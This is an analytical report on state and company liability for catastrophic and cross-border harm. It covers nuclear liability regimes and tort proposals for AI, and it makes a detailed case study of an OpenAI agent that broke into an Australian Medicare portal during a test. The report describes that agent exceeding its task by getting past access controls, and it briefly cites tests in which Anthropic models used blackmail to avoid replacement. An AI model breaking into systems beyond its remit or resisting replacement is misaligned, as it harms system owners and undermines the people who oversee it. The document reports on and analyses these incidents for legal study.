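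Vulnerable states keep their legal claims when they apply to the climate fund. This puts them in a better legal position than the Marshall Islands, which surrendered all claims over the nuclear tests in return for $150 million. But the Marshall Islands received the money, while applicants to the fund have no guaranteed sum. Donors get no protection from lawsuits by giving more, which may be one reason why contributions are so small. They might give more if the fund offered them a release from liability, but vulnerable states would be unwise to grant one before the money was secure and the losses could be reasonably estimated.

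## Why compensation after the event fails for catastrophes

In the disputes over the Trail smelter, the San Juan wetland and Cosmos 954, the state that paid could easily afford the compensation. But a catastrophe can cost more than the responsible company owns, and more than its government is able or willing to spend. Liability then leaves many victims uncompensated. It also does less to prevent the accident, because a company has no financial reason to avoid harm it could never pay for.

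### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analyzed how an injurer's limited assets affect safety. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats liability for $100,000 exactly like liability for $30,000, since he can lose no more than he has. If an accident has probability p and would cause harm H, the expected harm is p × H. But a party with assets A expects to pay only p × min(H, A), where min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A.

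Suppose a chemical company has $500 million, and its plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company's expected payment is only $500,000 because it can't pay more than it has. A containment wall would cost $400,000 a year and halve the risk. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $250,000, so a company that considers only its own money will not build it.

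The company might build the wall if it were liable only for carelessness. If a court would treat the wall as part of proper care, building it frees the company from liability and saves the full $500,000. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can therefore make a poor company safer than strict liability does. This is also a point in favour of due diligence as a standard for states, although victims get nothing if the accident happens anyway. If the wall cost $2 million a year, it would still be well worth building, but the company would not build it under either rule.

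A state can tax and borrow, so it can pay much more than a private operator, but its capacity is still limited. Suppose an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $50 trillion of harm abroad, and the state of origin could pay at most $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, and the state's expected payment is $500 million. A safety programme that halved the risk for $1 billion a year would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm annually but save the state only $250 million in expected payments. If there were only a one in five chance that anyone could make the state pay, the saving would fall to $50 million.

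The formula describes companies better than states, because governments also want to protect their own people and stay on good terms with their neighbours. They may therefore pay for safety that liability alone would not justify. The formula's implications are most worrying where nearly all the harm would fall abroad, because governments then have little need to protect their own people from it.

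### Caps and insurance in nuclear power

Governments met this problem early in the development of nuclear power, when companies hesitated to build reactors or supply parts for them without some protection from ruinous claims. Twenty years after Chernobyl, Julia Schwartz, head of legal affairs at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, described the bargain that resulted. The operator accepts strict liability and channelling, which makes it alone liable. In return, the law caps what it owes, though it must carry insurance up to the cap. Schwartz doubted that unlimited liability would necessarily help victims, because an accident may destroy the operator's main asset, the power station.

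The treaties set minimum amounts, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Fact Sheet on Transport and Transit of Nuclear Substances* (2025) lists. National laws can set higher ones.

| Convention | Minimum liability of the operator | Further money under the treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, as amended in 2004 | €700 million | For members of the Brussels Supplementary Convention, public money up to a total of €1.2 billion, then €300 million from all members jointly |
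| Vienna (1963) | $5 million at the 1963 gold price | None |
| Revised Vienna (1997) | 300 million SDR | None |
| Supplementary Compensation (1997) | 300 million SDR | A joint fund of 117.9 million SDR |

The figures for the joint funds come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026), which also lists the amounts in each country. The United States provides much more than the treaties require. The operator of a large reactor carries $500 million of insurance. If that runs out, the owners of all 94 American reactors must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, for a total of up to $15.35 billion including the insurance. Germany and Japan do not cap operators' liability, but they require large operators to have only €2.5 billion of financial security in Germany and ¥120 billion in Japan. Beyond those amounts,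 compensation depends on the operator's other assets and any money the government adds.

European liability caps have risen sharply. British operators were liable for only £140 million before 2022, according to the UK government's *Ratification of the UK's nuclear third party liability regime* (2022), and the limit is rising in steps to €1.2 billion. This is still small compared with the cost of a disaster such as Chernobyl, which Schwartz put at hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades. If that cost were $200 billion, the €1.5 billion available under the Paris and Brussels conventions would cover less than 1 per cent, and the American pool about 8 per cent.

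A low cap also weakens the incentive to be careful. A utility may own far more than €700 million, but if the law limits its liability to that amount, the cap replaces its assets in Shavell's formula.

Some liability caps are lower for harm abroad. Finnish operators have unlimited liability for damage in Finland but owe at most €1.2 billion for damage abroad. The US Department of Energy covers up to $16.59 billion for accidents inside the United States from its own activities, and up to $2 billion for those outside.

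Even below the cap, private insurers generally exclude some environmental damage and injury claims made more than ten years after an accident. The revised treaties allow thirty years for injury claims, because cancers can take that long to appear. Britain now sells its operators a state indemnity for the later claims. The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Correspondence from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026) records that operators took up €960 million of this cover in 2026.

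### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread fallout across Europe. Governments destroyed contaminated food and restricted farming, but no state brought a claim against the Soviet Union.

On 10 July 1986, Britain formally reserved the right to claim compensation from the Soviet Union for Chernobyl, but it wanted to assess the damage first, according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. It never made a claim. In Hansard (1996), the minister Nicholas Bonsor explained that the government had thought it "unrealistic" to expect the Soviet Union to pay, and by 1996 the Soviet Union no longer existed.

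Claims against the Soviet Union faced serious legal obstacles. It had joined none of the nuclear liability conventions and, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* noted soon after the accident, had never accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A claimant would have had to rely on the general duty to prevent harm, with no court able to hear the case. Governments with their own reactors may also have been reluctant to set a precedent.

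Joining the 1963 Vienna Convention before the Chernobyl accident would not have changed much for the Soviet Union's neighbours, because the minimum compensation the convention required would have reached only a small number of victims. People abroad depended on their own governments, which ended up paying for harm that came from another state. In Germany alone, about 300,000 people claimed compensation from the federal government.

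After the Chernobyl accident, governments discussed a treaty that would make states themselves liable for nuclear damage. They settled instead on higher liability caps and a joint fund under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation. The fund, at 117.9 million SDR, is tiny compared with the losses from Chernobyl.

### Fukushima

When a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011 and three reactors melted down, Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without proof of fault and without any cap. But the law required TEPCO to hold only ¥120 billion in financial security, and compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much.

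TEPCO could not have paid compensation for the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident from its own funds and survived. Later that year Japan set up a public body, financed by government bonds, to give the company money for compensation. TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities repay the money through levies over many years. In 2012 the state also took control of TEPCO by buying most of its voting shares.

The victims were paid because a rich state kept the company in business and lent it enough to meet their claims; unlimited liability did not achieve this by itself. Most of the victims were Japanese, so the government had strong political reasons to help them. It would have had weaker reasons to spend trillions of yen on people in another country.

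### When more money is not enough

At Fukushima the company could not pay but the state could. Other failures are harder to repair.

Insurance works by pooling many separate risks. Suppose that 1,000 factories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a $1 billion loss. If the accidents are independent, about one will happen each year, and an annual premium of little more than $1 million per factory will cover it. If the factories instead share a flaw that has the same 1 in 1,000 chance a year of destroying them all together, the average loss is unchanged, but $1 trillion falls due in a single year and the insurers go bankrupt. The oil funds avoid this problem because tanker accidents rarely happen together.

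Courts can award damages to relatives for lost income and grief, as an umpire did after the sinking of the *Lusitania*, but nobody can compensate the dead for what they lost. A disaster that kills whole families may also leave fewer people to claim. If a state owes damages only to survivors, the amount it owes for each additional death can fall as the disaster grows.

A global disaster may leave no one able to pay compensation and no court to order it. Compensation shifts a loss to someone who can bear it better, rather than undoing it, so it requires that someone is still well off. If a disaster wrecks every large economy, a surviving court could award $50 trillion, but no one could pay it. A company or state that foresees this will expect to pay nothing for the worst outcome, although it may still fear for its own survival.

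### Insurance, bonds and payment in advance

The most familiar remedy is compulsory insurance. The chemical company in the example would not insure voluntarily, because full cover at a fair price would cost $10 million a year, and $9.5 million of that would pay for losses the company could otherwise leave to its victims. If the law requires full cover, the company must take the whole expected harm into account when it decides whether to run the plant.

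In Shavell's model, the effect of insurance on safety depends on what insurers can see. If they can check a company's precautions and charge more for carelessness, the company will take proper care. If they cannot, a fully insured company has little reason to be careful and may take more risks than before. Shavell (2005) reached the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

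Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets avoids this problem but can be too strict. Shavell gave the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. If the law required its owner to have $2 million in assets, a company that could easily pay for the expected damage might have to close.

For very large losses, companies could also issue catastrophe bonds. Investors receive interest on money that a trustee holds in safe assets. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of that money goes to the victims, who can be paid even if the company fails. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. But covering a $10 trillion loss would mean persuading investors to set aside $10 trillion, and a global disaster could make the trustee's safe assets worthless.

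Payment in advance deals best with a disaster that might leave no survivors. Each year, the company or state would pay the expected harm, p × H, to the people it endangers or into a fund for their protection. This gives the payer a reason to reduce the risk even if no court could collect afterwards. In the earlier example, the state of origin would pay an affordable $5 billion a year instead of facing a $50 trillion bill it could not pay.

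Fair payment in advance is difficult to set because it depends on the probability of the disaster, which is hard to estimate. If experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the fair yearly payment could be anywhere from $10 billion to $1 million. Insurers correct their prices as accidents happen, but nobody can correct the price this way for a disaster that would happen only once. Existing law also gives people almost nothing for being exposed to a danger, so advance payment would need a new agreement. No payment would restore anyone's life, and people who never agreed to the risk could reasonably say that the money did not make it acceptable.

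### Punitive damages for near misses

The American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. His essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm was even greater. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes collecting the money after smaller accidents.

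In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm and came close to causing a much worse one. The damages would reflect the uninsurable risk the developer took as well as the harm that occurred. Weil explains that American law would have to change, because it requires victims to prove negligence and strictly limits punitive damages.

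Punitive damages for small accidents could give a developer a reason to prevent a disaster it could not pay for. As a simplified example, suppose a developer has $50 billion, and its system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose the system also has a 1 in 100 chance of a small accident with the same cause. If a court charges $10 billion in punitive damages for the small accident, which the developer can afford, the expected penalty is also $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

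If the chance of a near miss is only 1 in 10,000, the penalty would have to be $1 trillion, which the developer again could not pay. In this example, the possible harm is 200 times what the developer owns, so the scheme gives the full incentive only if near misses are at least 200 times as likely as the disaster. Weil accepts that liability is unlikely to deter disasters that are not usually preceded by near misses.

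Another objection is that developers might learn to prevent near misses without making a disaster less likely. An alarm that catches small errors would reduce the penalties even if it could not stop a large one. Weil agrees that this is a danger and proposes making the penalty depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the uninsurable risk, so that measures against one would also reduce the other. That is sensible in principle, but courts would have to judge how close the link is, as well as the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

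The scheme deters better than it compensates. The people harmed in the near miss may receive a large sum, while millions of others who faced the same danger receive nothing. It would also be hard to apply to states, because the law of state responsibility does not allow punitive damages.

### Regulation as an alternative

These weaknesses make a fairly strong case for regulating dangerous activities instead. A regulator can require a wall before the plant opens or refuse a licence, whatever the company owns and whether or not anyone would survive an accident. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps in the governance of advanced AI until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central problem directly, because it makes developers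 bear the cost of risks they impose on others.

Weil's reply is persuasive for harms that developers can pay for. A company often knows more than its regulator, and liability gives it a reason to act on that knowledge, even when no rule covers the danger. A company that only has to obey safety rules also pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may run a plant whose risks outweigh its benefits. But when a single accident could kill millions of people, the threat of damages is a poor substitute for stopping the most dangerous activities in advance.

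The two approaches can support each other, and Shavell thought a combination would work best because each is imperfect. A regulator can make insurance a condition of a licence and inspect the precautions that insurers cannot easily check. It can also require companies to report near misses. Without these reports, Weil's penalties would often fail because nobody outside the company would know about the near misses.

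When the danger crosses a border, liability also gives the state of origin a financial reason to adopt stricter rules, even if it has to pay only part of the losses abroad.

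## Tracing harm from AI to a developer and a state

Before a state owes anything for harm from AI, someone must trace the harm to a company or person, and then to something the state did or failed to do. In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. An agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a web browser, and choose its own steps towards a goal. The break-in is unusually easy to trace because OpenAI admitted it, but Australia would probably still fail if it claimed compensation from the United States.

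### The Medicare breach

In an internal OpenAI test, an agent had to find figures on Australian medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got past the access controls of a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

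The agent read parts of some internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, deleted data or retained access. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) described the portal as containing private information, but Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reported that the portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems with individual claims and payments.

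| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach |
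| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

Stone (2026) calculated in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it. OpenAI emailed the report to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and accepted that it should have told the government sooner.

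Australia's own systems failed to detect the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the investigation would examine this failure. Marles said that the agent's contacts with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Documents tabled later suggest that at least one of these contacts, with the Institute of Health and Welfare, was not.

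### Australia's response

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained that this would be difficult because the offence of unauthorised access requires intention or knowledge. An AI agent can have neither in law because it has no legal personality, so a prosecutor would have to prove the company's own fault for something it may not have directed or foreseen. HeadTopics reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

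On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered after the breach. It plans a regulator that can test AI models and punish companies that break safety rules or fail to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A prosecutor could then concentrate on the company's precautions, which would avoid the difficulty Hattie described.

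Australia had not yet made reporting compulsory when some headlines said it had. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations are for officials to consider reporting rules, with no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, and it had not published the full review by December.

None of these measures is a claim against the United States. Australia had a weak legal case for such a claim. It also had political reasons to avoid one, since Washington already objected to Australia's rules on social media and online safety, as The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes.

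### Attribution and harm

Australia would first have to ask whether the break-in was the United States' own conduct. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that nobody has suggested the US government ordered it, and that OpenAI does not seem to have ordered it either. International law would not attribute OpenAI's conduct to the United States, because OpenAI is a private company and was not exercising public powers. Talita Dias, a lawyer at the non-profit Partnership on AI, agrees in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state.

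The answer would change if a government department had run the agent. Departments are organs of the state, and a state is responsible for their acts even when they exceed their instructions. The United States could then hardly defend itself by arguing that the agent had exceeded its task.

Because OpenAI was in charge of the agent, Australia would have to argue that the United States failed in its own duty to prevent significant harm. The threshold for significant harm is low, but the data breach may not meet it. The United States would cite Prime Minister Albanese's description of the breach's direct implications as "minor". OpenAI said the information accessed included aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, but it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

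Australia's clearest loss is the cost of finding out what happened. Stone argues that governments should not have to pay for such clean-ups, and the International Court of Justice ordered Nicaragua to pay for some of Costa Rica's investigations, though not for regular salaries. If Australia mostly used staff it already employed, it could claim little more than the cost of outside experts and any repairs it would not otherwise have made. The portal was old, so the United States could argue that Australia should have replaced it anyway.

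The threshold also deals poorly with small harms spread over many countries. OpenAI has told dozens of third parties about harmful activity by its models. If each affected state lost only a little, perhaps none would have a claim, even if the total damage was considerable.

### Does the duty cover digital harm?

Suppose the agent had shut down the pumps of a waterworks and left a city without water. The harm would clearly be significant, but it is less clear that there is a duty to prevent it.

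The International Law Commission's 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. In the waterworks case, the stopped pumps are a physical consequence, and no government's policy decision comes between the agent and the damage. But the drafters were thinking of activities such as chemical works, whose harm follows from the properties of the materials involved, whereas an agent can do harm by sending ordinary commands to a machine. A court could decide the waterworks case either way, but it would struggle to bring copied statistics within the articles.

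Australia could instead rely on the broader duty in *Corfu Channel*, which forbids a state to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of others. Dias writes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory. In her view, the duty protects companies and individuals abroad as well as governments, and it applies whether the agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. The main weakness of such a claim, as she acknowledges, is that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and an agent's actions may be hard to predict.

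In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that states already have a duty to regulate the development of AI because it could cause human extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle and the right to life. Under the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law, governments should not delay action against grave or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them.

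Their argument helps with foreseeability, because a precautionary rule would require a government to act without waiting for proof that a disaster was likely. But it would not help Australia with a claim over a statistics portal, because nobody's life was in danger. It is also more useful for demanding regulation than for obtaining compensation. The International Court held in *Pulp Mills* that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof, so a claimant would still have to show that the missing regulation caused its loss. People abroad face a further obstacle, because the United States has long denied that the main treaty on civil and political rights, which contains the right to life, binds it outside its territory.

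Other governments doubt that any general duty of due diligence exists for digital activity. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology, but called this a voluntary norm. In statements the UN published in 2021, the United States and Britain said that state practice had not yet established a binding rule. Japan and the Netherlands took the opposite view.

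States probably have some duty concerning cross-border hacking, at least for serious harm that they know about, even though they rarely act as if bound by such a rule. *Corfu Channel* stated its duty in general terms, and it would be odd if a state had to warn its neighbours about mines but could ignore a known danger to their hospitals because it came through a computer network. In 2025 the International Court of Justice also applied the duty of prevention to greenhouse gases, which nobody had in mind in the *Trail Smelter* case. The United States has not accepted a duty concerning hacking, however, and a claimant would need its consent to bring the dispute before the Court.

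### What the United States knew

The United States could not have stopped this intrusion as it happened, because even OpenAI did not know about it until August. It is harder to say whether American officials should have recognised the general danger of letting such agents operate freely on the internet.

Dias mentions that Anthropic, another American developer, had already reported tests in which its models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. A properly informed government would have known by June 2026 that an agent might use harmful means to complete a task, but it would have had less reason to expect an attack on a foreign government's website during a search for spending figures.

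The danger became easier to foresee in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several other targets during tests. OpenAI then reviewed what its models had been doing, which is how it found the Medicare breach. If a similar agent broke into a foreign hospital in 2027, American officials would struggle to claim that they could not have foreseen it. *Corfu Channel* requires a state to have actual knowledge, so the reports that companies had sent to the government would become important evidence.

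### American rules as evidence of care

Under the standard in the 2001 articles, a careful state would have required permission for a dangerous activity, had the risks to other countries assessed, and warned the states it might affect. The United States did not require a licence to train a frontier model or test an agent on the open internet.

US federal law made it a crime to break into computers, including many abroad, but the main statute generally requires intent, which raises the same difficulty as the Australian offence. A 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. After that, federal testing of new models relied largely on voluntary agreements with developers.

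The laws of individual US states also count, because international law treats California as part of the United States. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to send summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models to the state. They must also report critical safety incidents to a California state office, normally within 15 days of discovery.

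This is evidence of care, and it extends to models that a company has not released. But the Act targets much worse accidents than the Medicare breach. It sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or such a risk. The Act also does not require a developer to tell the foreign victim. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

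Australia could add that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A federal government that tries to remove its states' safety rules without replacing them cannot easily cite those rules as evidence of its own care. The United States could reply that few countries regulated AI agents more strictly, and that Australia itself had no law requiring developers to report such breaches. This reply has some force because the required standard depends partly on what other governments do. But the United States is home to the company that ran the agent and had far more opportunity to control it.

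Finally, Australia would have to show that better rules would have prevented the breach. Walsh said that a developer can prevent such attacks simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet. A rule that kept agents without normal safeguards off the open internet would therefore probably have prevented it. A duty to notify would have shortened the delay, but nobody has shown that the delay led to further damage.

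Australia therefore has a fairly strong complaint about lax regulation but a weak claim for compensation. The United States would face much greater legal risk if the agent had disabled a hospital.

### From training to use

OpenAI trained the Medicare agent, ran it and gave it its task. In many other cases, several companies in different countries would be involved.

Suppose an American developer trains a model and sells access to it. A firm in Singapore uses the model to build a billing agent, which runs on servers in Ireland. A customer in Kenya tells the agent to collect unpaid bills, and the agent destroys the records of a hospital in Peru.

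| Link in the chain | What care might involve | Candidate state |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Testing whether the model gets round access controls | United States |
| Release | Withholding the model or adding safeguards | United States |
| Hosting | Keeping logs and stopping harmful activity | Ireland |
| Deployment | Limiting the agent's tools and passwords | Singapore |
| Use | Giving lawful and clear instructions | Kenya |

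Peru can claim from any of the four states in the table only if it shows that the state knew or should have known of the danger, could have reduced it, and failed to take appropriate care. Ireland may not know what a particular server is doing, and Kenya could not reasonably supervise every customer who gives instructions to an agent.

Loris Degioanni, the technology chief of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy begins with something a person gives it, such as a task, a password or a tool. That is a good reason to look closely at the firm in Singapore, which may have given a billing agent far more access than it needed. But if the model has a hidden tendency to get around restrictions, thousands of firms may be using it, and none of them can examine its training. The developer and its regulators are then much better placed to find the fault. The AI host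 state has the strongest connection to such a defect, although the training may have happened years before the harm.

The location of the servers may not show which state is responsible. OpenAI and an Australian partner plan a large data centre in Sydney, and Anthropic has a local partner for one in Queensland. If an American model running in Sydney broke into the Medicare portal, no signal would need to cross a border. The United States could argue that the activity took place in Australia, even though the training, and perhaps the decision to release the model, took place under American rules. A test based only on server location would let AI host states escape responsibility whenever their companies rented computers abroad.

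### Hosted models and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A developer that keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests can record what the model does, repair a fault for everyone, or cut off a dangerous user. OpenAI could trace the Medicare breach only because it had kept records. Its review covered billions of test and training runs.

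A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of this control. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, train it further and remove its safeguards. The developer usually has no record of what these copies do and no way to recall them. If an altered copy damages the Peruvian hospital, investigators may not be able to tell which model it was made from.

How a developer releases a model affects when the state must take care. With a hosted model, the AI host state can order the developer to correct a problem after release, so the state's duty continues while the model runs. With open weights, the state cannot effectively control the model after publication, so a careful government would need to know beforehand how dangerous the model might become once someone had removed its safeguards. The Czech trade publication Computertrends reports in *Austrálie zpřísňuje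 dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* that Australia's plan includes compulsory assessment of open models.

The developer's state can argue that the person who altered the model caused the harm. This is a good defence if the alteration gave the model a dangerous ability it had lacked. It is a poor one if the original model already had the ability and the user only removed safeguards that were widely known to be easy to remove. In that case the state cannot put all the blame on the user, because it let the developer release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

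Open weights help investigators because outside researchers can test the original model without asking the developer for access. Such tests may show whether the model had the tendency that caused the harm, but they do not identify who ran a particular copy.

### When several models contribute

Agents from different developers can also cause a single loss together. Suppose three models take part in an attack that costs a port $300 million. Logs show that model A caused half the damage. The developers of models B and C kept no usable logs, so nobody can divide the other half between B and C. Assume that the AI host states of all three developers failed to take proper care, and that no one can make state C pay.

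| Rule | State A pays | State B pays | State C pays | Loss left with the port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, with the claim made against A | $300m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Proportional shares, only as far as proved | $150m | $0 | $0 | $150m |
| Proportional shares, dividing the unknown half equally | $150m | $75m | $0 | $75m |
| Presumption against those without logs | $150m | $150m | $0 | $0 |

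Under joint liability, each state owes the whole loss, and the port's government can choose which one to pursue. State A could then seek contributions from B and C, but it would bear the risk that they did not pay. This approach protects the victim best, and the International Law Commission's reading of *Corfu Channel* gives it some support, at least where nobody can separate one state's part of the injury. However, A would pay first for everyone even though its developer kept the best records, and other developers might conclude that keeping records is risky.

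Proportional shares are fairer to A and resemble the shares of emissions that claimants have proposed in climate cases. But emissions are easier to add up than the contributions of AI models. If one model finds a weakness and another exploits it, the attack may need both, and assigning 50 per cent to each would then have little meaning. Proportional shares also leave the port to bear a state's share of the loss if that state cannot or will not pay.

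Under the last rule, a state whose developer kept no logs is presumed responsible for all the harm that others' logs do not account for, unless it can prove a smaller share. B therefore owes the remaining $150 million and can try to recover part of it from C. This rule gives developers a reason to keep records and puts the burden of proof on those who could most easily have preserved the evidence. It has modest support in international law, since the International Court has been willing to relax the burden of proof in some cases.

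The presumption would work well for hosted models but is much harder to justify for open weights, because the developer cannot log what happens on other people's machines. A court could instead apply it to whoever ran the copy, but that person may be impossible to find. Logs can also be false or incomplete, so an independent expert would have to check them before a court used them to reduce anyone's share.

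A state can reasonably object to paying for a private company's failure to keep records if it required logs and the company secretly destroyed them. If the state never required them, the missing logs are evidence that it did not take enough care.

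## Whether risk and profit alone create a duty to pay

Anyone who claims compensation for harm from AI has to trace the harm to a developer and then to a state. People who live with a danger that has not yet hurt anyone have no harm to trace, but two moral arguments would entitle them to money anyway. The first is that whoever endangers people owes them something, even if no accident follows. The second is that a state that gains from a risky industry owes something to people who bear the risk without sharing the gains. These arguments are separate because danger and profit do not always occur together.

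### Paying people for being in danger

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), described three ways of treating an action that might injure other people:

- Forbid it, and punish anyone who does it even if nobody gets hurt.
- Allow it, provided that whoever does it compensates the people it injures.
- Allow it, provided that whoever does it compensates everyone it endangers, whether or not it injures them.

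In the earlier example, a corroded solvent tank stood above a town for twenty years without splitting. If everyone in danger deserves payment, the upstream state owes the townspeople for all twenty years. Nozick found this plausible if imposing a risk on people already crosses the boundary of their rights, perhaps because the risk frightens them.

Another argument for a duty to pay is based on luck. Handfield and Pisciotta (2005), in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, discuss a case in which two people carelessly fired towards the same man and only one hit him. The other missed by luck, so it seems odd that only one should have to pay. The philosopher David McCarthy holds people liable for the risks they impose, which would make both shooters liable. Handfield and Pisciotta concede that the argument from luck begs the question, although they think it has enough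 force to justify considering alternatives. Someone who believes that liability depends on harm will deny that luck is irrelevant.

The main objection to paying for danger alone is that a danger which never materialises leaves no loss to repair. Nozick himself defines full compensation as enough to make a person no worse off than he would have been without the action. If the tank never splits and the townspeople never learn of the corrosion, they are no worse off, so full compensation is zero. If they do learn of it, they may lose sleep, pay for a second water supply and get less for their houses. Those losses are real, but they depend on people's fear rather than the actual danger.

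A better argument is that people normally charge for taking risks. As Nozick notes, workers in dangerous jobs earn higher wages whether or not they have an accident. The townspeople would probably have wanted payment for living below the tank, but nobody asked them. This is a good reason to pay people while they are in danger, but a weaker one once the danger has passed.

Paying people for bearing a risk is also a poor substitute for compensating those who are injured. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines ten million people who live under flight paths but get no benefit from air travel. Each has a one in a million lifetime chance of being seriously injured by falling debris, so about ten injuries are expected. One scheme would pay $500,000 to each injured person. The other would pay 50 cents to each of the ten million. Both schemes cost about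 $5 million and offer each person the same expected payment. But under the second, a farmer who loses his arm gets only 50 cents, which Endörfer considers callous even if the farmer had agreed to it beforehand.

Nozick pointed out that people could pool their small payments to compensate whoever is injured, which would turn one scheme into the other. Ten million people in several countries would find that hard to organise, and the poorest might sensibly spend their 50 cents on something more urgent. It would be better for the state of origin to guarantee the $500,000 itself.

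A right not to be endangered would also forbid nearly all activity, because almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two solutions, which are to count only risks above some threshold or to allow the risks but require compensation for each, and finds serious practical problems with both. Nozick had a similar difficulty with thresholds, since someone who thinks that stealing a penny violates a person's rights cannot easily say what chance of harm is too small to matter.

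The practical problems are less serious between states than between individuals. Governments already use a threshold of significant harm, and one government could pay another a single sum each year instead of paying for each risk separately. But the callousness objection remains. The danger alone is therefore a good reason to require a state of origin to make sure future victims will be paid, but a weak reason to make it pay everyone it endangers.

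That guarantee is worthless against a disaster that would leave nobody able to pay. This is the strongest argument for payment in advance, but the more natural response to such a danger is to forbid the activity that creates it. One principle proposed in Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* is that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair.

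### One-sided risks

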